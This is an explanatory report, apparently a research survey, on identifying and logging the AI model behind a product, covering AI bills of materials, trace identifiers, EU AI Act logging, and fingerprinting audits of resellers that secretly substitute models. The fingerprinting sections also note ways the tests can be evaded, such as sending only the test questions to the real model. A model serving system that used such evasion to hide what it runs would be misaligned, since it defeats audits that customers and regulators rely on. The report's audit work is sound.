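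A is less likely to produce anything as helpful, because the G7 guidance is for AI systems and A may not realise it sells one. A would probably write an ordinary SBOM, which might not mention B's service. The guidance therefore works best for firms that already know they supply AI.

B could write its entry in either of the two main formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, and an author can attach a *model card*, a document describing what a model is for and where it performs badly. It also has a separate section for outside services and their addresses, which suits a hosted model. SPDX has had fields for AI and for datasets since version 3. Agreeing on what to put in these fields has been harder. Participants at a government summit in July 2025 complained that everybody was making SBOMs for AI differently, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026).

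### Hashes, signatures and attestations

When a firm downloads a model, an investigator can identify the model with near certainty. Copies of the same file always produce the same hash, and with a modern hash function it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same hash. If B had downloaded C's model and listed its hash, anyone with access to B's server could recalculate the hash and compare it with the listed one.

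A matching hash shows that the files are the same, but not who made them. To show who made them, the model provider can add a digital signature. The provider signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a way to do this for models, which often consist of many files. The signing tool calculates a hash for every file and signs a list of the hashes, so the check fails if someone later changes even a settings file.

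A *provenance attestation* goes further by giving a signed statement of where a software or model file came from and how it was made. In-toto, a widely used framework, gives these statements a standard structure that pairs a file's hash with claims about the file, which might name its source code, its training data and the computer that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance about the build. The first level only requires the producer to supply the information. The second requires a build service to sign it, and the third also requires that service to have strong protections against tampering.

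Developers can produce this evidence while they train a model, which is more reliable than asking someone to reconstruct the details a year later. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes a tool called AIBoMGen, which creates a signed list during training and includes hashes and in-toto attestations.

Searching by hash can miss products that use a modified version of a faulty model. Developers often compress a model or train it further before using it, which changes the hash but may leave the fault in place. For example, the hash of Cursor's Composer 2 would not match that of Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor built it on. The G7's model description has a field for a model's *lineage*, meaning the earlier models it came from, so a search for Kimi K2.5 could still find Composer 2 if Cursor had filled in that field.

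These methods prove much less about hosted models. C could publish a signed hash of the model behind its service, and B could copy the hash into its own list and check the signature. But B can't calculate the hash of a file on C's servers, so it would know only that C had signed the hash. If C switched to a cheaper model and left the old hash in place, B's checks would still pass.

Protected hardware could help identify the model. Erfan and colleagues mention research systems that use such hardware to verify facts about a model, such as how its developer trained it. To establish which model read the claimant's text, the hardware would have to verify which model was running at the time. That information belongs in run-time records rather than component lists.

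### Why ordinary scanners miss models

An SBOM generator designed for libraries can easily overlook a model. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a few lines of Python load a language model from Hugging Face. The project's dependency file would normally list the library that loads the model, but the model's name appears only in the code, as text passed to that library. The code also doesn't specify a version, so by default it loads whatever version Hugging Face currently offers under that name.

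Yasmin and colleagues studied 401 open-source projects that used pre-trained models for their core functions. Only 21.2% documented the models outside the code. Anyone looking for the models in the other projects would have to search the code.

Records of model changes are also patchy. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. They compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases and found that developers had added, removed or replaced models in 406, about a third as often as they changed libraries. Developers documented model changes less routinely than library changes, but when they did, they more often explained their reasons. Projects also tended to add new models without removing old ones, so an investigator who finds several models in the code may have to work out which the product still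 uses.

Both studies looked at open-source projects, where anyone can read the code. For commercial apps, researchers have to take the finished product apart, as Liu and colleagues did with their Android scanner. Of the 11,081 distinct AI components it identified, 10,285 were software packages or the functions inside them, 644 were model files and 120 were web requests. Liu and colleagues say the number of web requests was small partly because apps had only recently begun calling AI over the network. Their apps dated from 2019 to 2023, so a scan of current apps would probably find many more web requests.

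The scanner correctly identified 91% of the AI components in the sample that the researchers checked by hand, and 97% of the components it flagged were AI. But the researchers checked only what their software had extracted from the apps. If an app assembled a model's web address while running, the scanner might never extract the address, and the miss wouldn't affect the score. Developers also disguise names in their code to make copying harder. In half of the apps from an older collection, at least 12% of the file names were disguised, and the researchers tried to reverse this but failed.

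Apps that use language models rarely contain the model. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) examined 149 Android apps and found that 111 used OpenAI's models and 41 used Google's, with some apps using more than one supplier. Only four used a local model from an open-source supplier, so the hash field would be "unknown" for most of these apps.

### Following the text out of the app

Researchers can also run an app and watch where it sends data. In *What's On Your Mind?* (2026), Georgiou, Lu and colleagues did this with popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching, and compared the results with the apps' privacy policies. They studied 25 apps but could fully use only 20, because the others required an access code from an employer or healthcare provider.

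According to their policies, 14 of the 25 apps send user data to outside AI providers, but only five policies name those providers. The other nine use general terms such as "AI services". Of the 11 apps whose policies don't mention outside AI, three have an AI chatbot as their main feature. These three may run their own models, so their policies may be accurate.

To see where users' words went, the researchers typed a distinctive phrase into 12 of the apps. They could use five of these and decrypt their traffic, and in all five the phrase went to the app company's own servers. The researchers couldn't trace it further, because the traffic leaving the phone would look the same whether the company's server passed the text to OpenAI, another vendor or nobody. The claimant would have the same problem, because the insurer's website sends the text to the insurer.

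Sometimes the supplier can be identified from the app itself. A coaching app called Rocky sent its messages directly from the phone to Amazon's voice generator, which its privacy policy did not mention. Rosebud, a journaling app, calls its models from its own servers, but the app downloaded a file listing the models in use. One was Google's Gemma, although the privacy policy named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq.

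The Rosebud file is effectively a small component list that the company left where researchers could find it. But it has limits, because anyone can download and run Gemma, and Google may never have received any journal entries. A component list therefore needs to include who runs each model as well as who produced it.

### How complete are the lists?

The largest measurement of SBOMs for AI covers models on Hugging Face. Erfan and colleagues started with 2.9 million public models and kept those with more than 100 downloads. They then used a free tool from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, to generate an SBOM for each of 97,940 models. The tool scores each SBOM's completeness out of 100, and the mean was 54.31.

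The score comes from five categories with different weights. In each category, the tool multiplies the share of fields present by the category's weight.

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

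The points add up to about 57, and penalties for missing important fields account for the rest of the difference. The mean makes the lists look better than they are, because the 20 points for required fields come from fields such as the list's serial number and format version. Any valid list has these, and they give an investigator no information about the model.

A field can also be present but uninformative. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had meaningful content. About 73% of the lists included a licence, and 39% named a dataset.

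Some of the gaps may come from the tool. Nearly every list scored exactly 40% for metadata, which would be unlikely if the scores depended on how carefully thousands of people had documented their models. The tool probably could not find certain facts on Hugging Face, or the platform has no standard place for them.

Tools that collect information during training may do better. *AIGen* (2026) describes one that combines records from the training process with a language model that reads the project's code and documentation. In a test on eight open-source projects, it filled in 124 fields. Evaluators rated 59% of them perfect and 32% good, and found serious gaps or factual errors in the other 9%. Eight small projects are too few to show how the tool would handle a commercial product. The ratings also cover only the quality of the fields it filled in, so they can't be compared directly with the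 54.31.

Models on Hugging Face are also an unusually easy case, because their files and documentation are public. The 54.31 figure measures how well someone can describe a model they already know about, not how often the makers of ordinary software list the models they call. There seem to be no good data on how often they do.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act will require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation, as CISA notes. This requirement applies from December 2027, later than the Act's reporting duty. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski, the SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, but the Act doesn't specify a field for relationships. The legal minimum is therefore lower than CISA's guidance recommends.

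The Act might not reveal hosted models. It defines an SBOM as a record of the components *included in* a product's software, and a model on another firm's servers is arguably not included. A model file inside a phone app is much more clearly included, although the Act has no special fields for models. The Act's exception for purely online services may also exclude A's claims software and B's fraud score.

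Manufacturers also don't have to publish their SBOMs. Authorities can ask for them, but a claimant would have no right under the Act to see one. Still, a manufacturer that has to prepare a list for a regulator may start asking its suppliers what their products contain, and A could find out about C that way.

### What a product can call and what it called

Even a complete and accurate list of a product's components does not record which of them was used in a particular event. Suppose B's list names two models, C's hosted model and a smaller one that B runs itself whenever C's service is slow. The list would be correct, but it wouldn't show which model produced the 0.31. This arrangement is plausible. Yasmin and colleagues found that 52.6% of the projects they studied used more than one pre-trained model, and classed 37% of the models in those projects as interchangeable, meaning that one could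 replace another without disrupting the rest of the system.

It is also possible that no model ran. B might skip the consistency check for small claims, or use a default number when both models fail to respond, and the list would be the same as if a model had run.

A list can also be out of date by the time an incident happens. Suppose B made its list in January, C silently updated its model in February, and the claimant's pipe burst in March. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every new version or update of the software, but B hasn't released anything since January and doesn't know about C's update. B's January list is therefore still its latest, even though it describes a version of the model that C has replaced.

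The claimant's lawyer would still learn from B's list that firm C exists and that the claim text may have passed through C's servers. The lawyer could then write to both firms and ask them to preserve their records of the claim, which they might not have deleted yet if the request came soon enough.

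## What must be logged to show what a model did?

The lawyer's letter helps only if firm B recorded something useful when it scored the claim. If B's log contains only a time, an address and a code for success or failure, an investigator can learn that B's server contacted firm C's, but not which model answered or what B did with the answer. About a dozen more details would supply most of the missing information. Most are easy to record, but some are private, some are trade secrets, and the firms that would have to record them are the ones a claimant might sue.

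### A record for the denied claim

Suppose B scored the claim on 14 March 2026 and kept this record, which is as fictional as the firms.

| Field | B's entry | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2026, 09:12:07 UTC | Presence, and identity if C knows what it was running then |
| Trace identifier | 5f2c…2835 | All three parts, by linking B's record to A's and C's |
| Calling feature | ClaimCheck Score 8.2, consistency check | Presence |
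| Model requested | c-text-latest | Identity |
| Model that answered | c-text-latest (C returned no version) | Identity |
| C's response number | r-88104 | Identity |
| Settings | Temperature 0; B's instructions, version 14 | Identity and contribution |
| Input | Hash of the claim text; full copy stored separately | Contribution |
| Output | 0.31 | Contribution |
| Fallback | None used | Presence and identity |
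| Use of the result | Added 16 points; sent a score of 74 to A | Contribution |

B's log needs separate entries for the model B requested and the model that answered, because they can differ. C can attach the label "c-text-latest" to a new model at any time. Here C sends the same label back, so B's record shows which service answered but not which version. C can use the response number to look up the version if C kept its own record.

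The settings include the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, and the instructions that B sent with the claim text. B could change the consistency number by rewording those instructions, even if C's model stayed the same. An investigator also needs the settings to run a *replay*, which means rerunning a past case with the model's part unchanged, altered or removed.

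The fallback entry shows whether the answer came from C's model, B's own smaller model or a default number. B should also write a record when no model runs. Otherwise, a missing record could mean either that no model ran or that the record was lost.

The last row is the most specific to embedded components and the easiest to forget. It lets an investigator subtract the model's 16 points from the score. To establish whether the model contributed to the denial, the investigator also needs firm A's record, which should show the insurer's threshold and whether anybody reviewed the denial. Subtraction works here because B's formula adds points. If the formula combined its inputs in a more complicated way, the investigator would need a replay.

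### How a trace identifier joins the records

A *trace identifier* is a code that travels with a request, so that investigators can match up the records that different systems keep of it. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a specification from the organisation that sets standards for the web, defines a common format. Software attaches a line called `traceparent` to each web request. For the denied claim, it might be:

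`00-5f2c9a1e7b3d4086a9c1e4f70b6d2835-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01`

The first two characters give the format version. The next 32 identify the whole trace and stay the same from one firm to the next. The 16 after that identify a single request, and each system that records the request replaces them with its own code before sending the line on. The last two show whether the sender may have recorded the request.

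A's software would create the line when it asked B for a score, and B's software would send it on to C with the same 32 characters. The three firms' records would then match:

| Firm | Trace identifier | What its record adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5f2c…2835 | The claim number, the score of 74, the threshold of 70, the automatic denial |
| B | 5f2c…2835 | The 0.31, the 16 points, the version of the formula |
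| C | 5f2c…2835 | The version of the model, which C put into service in February |

The claimant knows only the claim number, so A has to store that number next to the identifier. Otherwise, an investigator could not find the claim's entries in the other two logs.

The W3C format has been a standard since 2020. Tracing software that follows it must pass the line on, but the standard doesn't require anyone to keep a record. Busy services often record only a sample of their requests to save money, and W3C gives the example of choosing 1 in 100 at random. If A, B and C each chose independently at that rate, the chance that all three had recorded the denied claim would be 1 in a million. The last two characters of the line let B and C follow A's choice, and if they did, the chance would be 1 in 100.

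Sampling suits engineers, who want to know how a service behaves overall, but the sample may not include the decision a particular claimant is disputing. A firm that makes decisions about individuals would have to record every decision.

### Which fields are optional

The W3C format links records without specifying what else they should contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes common names for the contents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to generative models, and gives each field a requirement level:

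| Detail | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation; provider | Required |
| Model requested | Required if available |
| Model that answered; response number; temperature | Recommended |
| Instructions, input and output | Opt-in |

B could therefore follow the conventions without recording which model answered or what it answered. The conventions also have no field for the 16 points, because they describe the model call and not what the software does next, so B would have to add one.

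Even the required provider field can be wrong. Several hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the monitoring software may not be able to identify whose model is handling a request. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one, and suggests checking the model names and the server address.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page now marks all these fields as moved to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that on 21 August the new repository still had "Development" status and no official release. A session description for May's Observability Summit North America (2026) called real-world adoption "uneven".

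Two good logs can be hard to combine if they use different names for the same things. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions* describes a case in an AI module for Drupal, a free system for building websites. The module had been recording calls under its own names, including a field called "model". A reader could not tell from that name whether it meant the model requested or the model that answered. The developers proposed recording the names from the shared GenAI conventions alongside the old ones.

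### Where the chain breaks

If B's software doesn't forward the identifier, C's software starts a new trace, as the monitoring company Dash0 explains. An investigator who tried to match the records by time instead would find about 100 possible requests if B sends C 50 a second and the two firms' clocks could be a second apart in either direction. The response number in B's record would identify the right one, which is a good reason to keep both the number and the identifier.

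B can also lose the identifier inside its own systems. If B queues claims and scores them overnight, the original web request will have ended before scoring starts, so B has to store the identifier with each queued claim.

In another version of the example, B forwards the identifier but logs only the final score of 74. A's and C's records would still match, and the evidence of the model's presence and identity would survive. If C had kept the text and the output, an investigator could prove without B's help that C's model read the claim and returned 0.31. But nobody could establish the model's contribution, meaning how much the 0.31 affected the score, unless B could rerun version 8.2 of its formula with the same claim history.

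A log can have the same gap even when B intends to keep good records. Many firms send all their model calls through a gateway, a server that manages and records them. Wang, in an article on the website of a company that sells gateways, points out that a gateway can record which model was requested and which one responded, but not work done inside the application. B's gateway would record the 0.31 but not the 16 points, which B's scoring program would have to record.

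Firms may also drop identifiers on purpose. A draft from the IETF (2024), which develops technical standards for the internet, warns that unauthorised parties could use trace information to infer a map of a managed network. B may have a commercial reason to drop them, if it doesn't want A to find out that it buys part of its product from C.

The identifier reveals little because it is a string of characters with no company names in it. Each firm can keep its own records private until a court or regulator asks for them. An optional companion line, `tracestate`, requires more caution because it can show which tracing systems handled the request. On the whole, secrecy justifies restricting access to the joined records, but it is a poor reason not to make them joinable.

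### Full copies, hashes and short retention

Privacy is a stronger objection. Claims can contain details of people's health, homes and finances, and someone could steal or misuse any extra copy. OpenTelemetry tells developers of monitoring tools not to record instructions, inputs and outputs by default, citing sensitivity, storage costs and regulation. For live products that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the log.

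The cost of storage depends on the model's inputs. If B scored a million claims a year, each with 10 kilobytes of text, full copies would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If each claim also came with 20 photographs of 3 megabytes, the total would be about 60 terabytes. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not keeping text, though it is more reasonable for images or video.

B could keep a hash of the input instead of the text. The insurer still has the claimant's words in its claim file, so an investigator could hash those and compare the result with B's record. A match would show that C's model received exactly that text, provided B had computed the hash from what it actually sent. A single extra space changes the hash, so B would need to hash the claim text exactly as it arrived, and separately from its own instructions.

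Hashing the output would not hide it. A consistency number with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. Short or predictable inputs have the same weakness. B can prevent guessing by adding a secret random value before hashing, but then it has to keep that value for as long as the hash might be needed.

| What B keeps | What an investigator can prove | What is lost |
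|---|---|---|
| Full copy of input and output | What the model received and returned; a replay is possible | Nothing, but B holds sensitive text for longer |
| Hash of the input, plus the output | That a text someone else kept is the one the model received | The text, if nobody else kept it |
| Full copy for 30 days, then a hash | Everything, if someone asks within 30 days | The text, for people who find out later |
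| Time, model names and score only | That a call took place, and which model B asked for | What the model received and returned |

A hash is almost as good as a full copy for the denied claim, because the insurer has the text, but it would prove almost nothing about a phone call that nobody else recorded. Short retention works well for harms that people notice immediately, such as an offensive reply from a chatbot, but badly for hidden components. The claimant might need a month to get an answer from the insurer, and longer to learn that B exists.

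A sensible compromise would be for B to keep full copies until the deadline for disputing a decision, then keep only hashes and scoring details. Nobody seems to have measured how often each type of record would have been enough to settle a real dispute.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems, but they have been postponed until December 2027. They would cover B's score if insurers used it to price health policies, but not the home insurance claim.

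Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help detect risks and significant modifications, monitor the product after its release, and oversee its use, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which reference database they searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the results. Article 12 has no such list for a system that prices health insurance, so B's log could meet the Article's general aims without recording the 16 points.

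Article 19 requires the provider, here B, to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records they keep under financial services rules.

Six months is a short time to keep logs for a hidden component. If B's system overpriced a health policy on 14 March, B could argue that it was free to delete the log after 14 September. A customer who compared prices at renewal the following March might find that the log had been deleted six months earlier.

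Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control. The insurer controls what it received from A, and B controls its formula and its side of the model call. C only supplies a component, so neither Article directly requires it to keep anything. Article 25 requires a written agreement, which B could use to make C keep its logs for just as long, but B would have to arrange this before anything went wrong. These Articles also don't give the customer a right to see the logs.

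### The two standards meant to fill in the details

Two technical standards are supposed to explain how to comply with Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundations and the European one connects them to the AI Act. Once the EU has formally cited a European standard, regulators presume that a firm following it complies with the matching parts of the law.

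Neither standard appears to have been published. Smith reported on 5 June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* is also listed as a final draft in an undated entry in a standards repository. The European standard is further behind. National standards bodies began reviewing it on 28 May, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is listed in the catalogue for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

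An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers much of the sample record. Its examples of what to log include inputs, outputs, decisions and the component that produced each entry. VDE's summary of the same draft also lists retries and fallbacks after a failure. The draft requires firms to make related entries traceable to one another, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

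Firms decide which events to log by assessing the risk, and must document and justify their criteria. This is reasonable when a firm understands the consequences of its product. But B, which never hears about denials or prices, might conclude in good faith that a consistency number is low-risk and not worth recording in detail. ISO/IEC acknowledges a related difficulty in the draft's introduction, where it warns that developers can't fully know what to log until the system is running.

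The European draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct, from automatic logs, enough of how a system was functioning to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The authorities and the provider do the checking. A log could meet this definition and still be useless to a customer, because a system can work as intended and still be wrong about one person.

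One clause in CEN's draft would require firms to keep some logs well beyond six months. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the firm would have to keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even when the person affected is unaware of it. Together, these provisions could require long retention in the cases where nobody knows a model was involved. They could also conflict with data protection law, which bars firms from keeping personal data longer than necessary. Overcharging for an insurance policy would probably not count as irreversible harm, since the insurer can refund the money.

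### Identifiers and labels that reach the customer

Investigators can use logs only if they know whom to ask for them. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that anyone dealing with the system could use to look up information linked to it. They proposed this partly because an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. They thought identifiers were most warranted for systems that could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

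Later work has focused on agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) considers shared systems for linking an agent's actions to the agent, its user or another responsible party. Ezell and colleagues' framework for analysing agent incidents relies on activity logs. OpenTelemetry's list now includes fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. A consistency check that returns one number isn't an agent, so it could easily lack an identifier under all of these schemes.

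A simple label in the product's output would suit it better. The *AI Content Disclosure Header* (2025), a draft web proposal, would let a website attach a machine-readable line to a page to disclose that AI generated or helped generate it. B could likewise return "74, model used" instead of "74". A's software could store the label with the claim, and the insurer could mention it in the denial letter.

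The label would show that a model was used without revealing C's name or B's formula, so it largely avoids the trade-secret objection. A label in a claim file doesn't need anyone's attention until there is a dispute, so it would still be useful even if labels on everything led customers to ignore them. But every company in the chain has to pass the label on, and A's software might have a field for a number and none for the label's text.

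### Logs that a firm can't quietly rewrite

The firms that keep these logs also have the most to lose from them. If B found after a complaint that its record showed 16 points, it could change the 16 to a 2, and the model would no longer appear to have made the difference.

A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. B computes a hash, a short code, for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If B later alters entry 500, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. B could hide the change by recalculating those hashes, so it also has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, perhaps once a day. The hash reveals nothing about the claims, but once the outsider has it, B can't rewrite any earlier entry without being caught.

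B can still delete personal data if it builds the chain from hashes of the claim texts. It can then delete the texts when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. ISO/IEC's draft mentions checking log data for tampering, but only as something logging *can* include.

The chain protects an entry only after B has written it, so if B records 2 points from the start, every hash will match. An investigator could catch this by recalculating the score from B's formula. B could also leave the model call out of the log, and A would not notice because it would still receive a score of 74. The best evidence of the missing entry would be in C's log, which would show the same trace identifier next to a call that B never recorded, but an investigator would need to know that C existed to look there.

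## Can an outsider tell which model is behind a product?

If a firm kept no useful log, or won't hand one over, an investigator can still question the product and compare its answers with those of known models. Researchers call this *fingerprinting*. It relies on differences in models' wording, the answers they tend to give and the facts they get wrong. It works well when the tester can choose the questions and read the replies. Firm B could test firm C's model this way, but the claimant could not.

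### Why the name can be wrong

Besides replacing the whole model, a provider can silently compress it to save money, limit how long it reasons before answering, or change the hidden instructions that accompany each request. Firm C could do any of these without changing the name "c-text-latest", and the same claim text might then get 0.45 instead of 0.31.

Some services also choose a model separately for each request. In February 2026, a paying user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex noticed that it had become slower, turned on its logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The user could tell only because the reply included the name of the model that had answered. The user posted the log on the forum Hacker News as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A message apparently from OpenAI staff, in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*,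 said that cybersecurity checks were rerouting some users and that OpenAI planned to add notifications.

A reseller can also change the model, charging for an expensive one while sending some or all of the requests to a cheaper one. Even without a reseller, a brand name can hide a model's origin, as Composer 2's did. Bruckner (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that one company's own-brand flagship gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

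### An audit of unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the official providers don't offer it. They first checked the published code of papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model over the network, 21 used at least one reseller. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the resellers' addresses, which led to more projects and resellers, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They found 17 resellers in total, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

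The researchers chose three popular resellers that sold all eight models they wanted to compare, and tested the 24 combinations of reseller and model in depth. Their fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the best match was not the advertised model. In another three, the best match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official service.

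| Reseller | Advertised model | Best match | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | The same |
| H | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 9% higher |
| A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About seven times as high |

In four of the 11 mismatches, the best match was a newer or larger model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, so not every mismatch suggests a cheaper replacement. The tool may have confused some closely related models. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it on six services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged those running the advertised model only 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 services running their advertised models would produce about one false alarm, far fewer than the 11 mismatches found.

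The tool can also correctly detect that a model is not the advertised one but name the wrong replacement, because it can only name models in its library. Two resellers apparently sold GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, yet the models they sold scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. That is surprisingly good for a model as small as GLM-4-9B, so the replacement may have been a stronger model missing from the library.

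An investigator who correctly identifies a model can still be badly wrong about how well it works. All three resellers passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

The audit shows that substitution is a risk with unofficial resellers, but it doesn't estimate how often the wrong model is supplied to ordinary software vendors, many of which buy directly from the provider or through a documented cloud service. The tests cover only September to December 2025. Four of the 17 resellers have since closed, so someone investigating a harm from that period might be unable to test the reseller involved.

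### False alarms and power

A test for substitution can wrongly flag an honest service, which is a *false alarm*, or miss a dishonest one. The test's *power* is its chance of catching a dishonest service, so a test with a power of 0.69 would catch about 69 out of 100 such services.

The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 services secretly use a substitute, and that a test has a power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 6.9%. It would flag about 35 of the 50 dishonest services but also about 66 of the 950 honest ones, so roughly two-thirds of the flagged services would be honest. If the false-alarm rate were 0.3%, the test would flag only about three honest services, and more than 90% of its flags would be correct.

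### Scoring replies with the advertised model

False alarms are hard to avoid because honest providers run the same model in different ways. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that served the same model. Its test flagged 14 of the pairs because of real differences in how the providers compressed the model and in the low-level software they used to run it.

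Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for many of these differences. The tester needs a copy of the advertised model, so an outsider can use the test only for open-weight models. It has five steps:

1. Send 200 different prompts to the service and save the replies.
2. Run each reply through the copy of the advertised model. For every *token* (a word or part of a word), the model gives the probability that it would have written that token next. The less likely the token, the higher its "surprise".
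3. Calculate a score for each reply: its total surprise minus the amount expected if the advertised model had written it, divided by the standard deviation. If the total is 60, the expected amount is 45 and the standard deviation is 4, the score is (60 − 45) / 4 = 3.75.
4. Repeat the calculation for temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, and keep the temperature at which the average score is closest to zero.
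5. Count the replies that score above 3, and flag the service if there are too many.

The fourth step makes the test more tolerant of legitimate differences between providers. Running the model at a higher temperature makes all its replies more surprising, and this step largely cancels that out. But if a provider sends one request in ten to another model, some of those replies will look odd at any temperature.

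The tester sets a limit on odd replies by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest provider might use. The limit is high enough to keep false alarms at or below about 5% for each combination. In the study, it ranged from five to eight replies out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 apparently honest services that sold either Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%, and most were well below 1%. To test how often the method detected substitution, they mixed actual replies from substitute models into sets of genuine replies. When substitutes wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor.

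The test did worst when the substitute was a close relative of the advertised model. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the replies. Silent updates often replace a model with a close relative, so a service that passes this test may still have been silently updated. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions to every request, although nothing else suggested that the service was running the wrong model.

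### Asking about facts a model barely knows

Outsiders can't download firm C's model, so they need a test that uses only questions and answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change each time. The test uses facts between these extremes, for which a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently. A consistent wrong answer is as useful as a correct one because the tester only checks whether the two services agree.

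The tester first asks the official service to suggest obscure facts with numerical answers. They then ask about each fact again under different settings and keep the questions that always get the same answer. They can also drop questions that a cheaper model answers the same way.

Next, the tester asks the official service the remaining questions once more to see how often its answers change. Suppose 5 out of 300 change. Allowing for chance, the true rate of change could be as high as about 4.3%, or 13 out of 300.

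Finally, the tester asks the suspect service the same questions. With that allowance, the test would flag the service if it disagreed on 20 or more of them, because an honest service would disagree that often less than 5% of the time.

Among 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 complete substitutions that would have made economic sense, and it wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest services. A later round with newer models added 28 honest trials, also with no false alarms. These results are very good, but with 44 honest trials in total, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

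Partial substitution was harder to catch. In simulations based on saved replies from eight pairs of models, the method reached 95% power when cheap substitutes handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the pair, and when substitutes of a similar class to the original handled between 22% and 55%. A reseller that replaced one request in ten would be more likely to escape detection. A reseller that recognised the test questions could also send only those to the real model.

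Fang and colleagues also tested services on real reseller platforms and flagged 7 of the 28 for which they give detailed results. Six of the seven were selling Claude models. The researchers could not see what caused the mismatches, so they treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of substitution.

### Identifying the model inside a finished application

Both methods are meant for services that pass questions directly to a model. The developer of a finished application usually adds instructions and filters, which may block a tester's questions. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tried the standard questions from three earlier fingerprinting tools on a filter that rejects off-topic requests. The filter rejected between 62% and 92% of the questions, depending on the tool.

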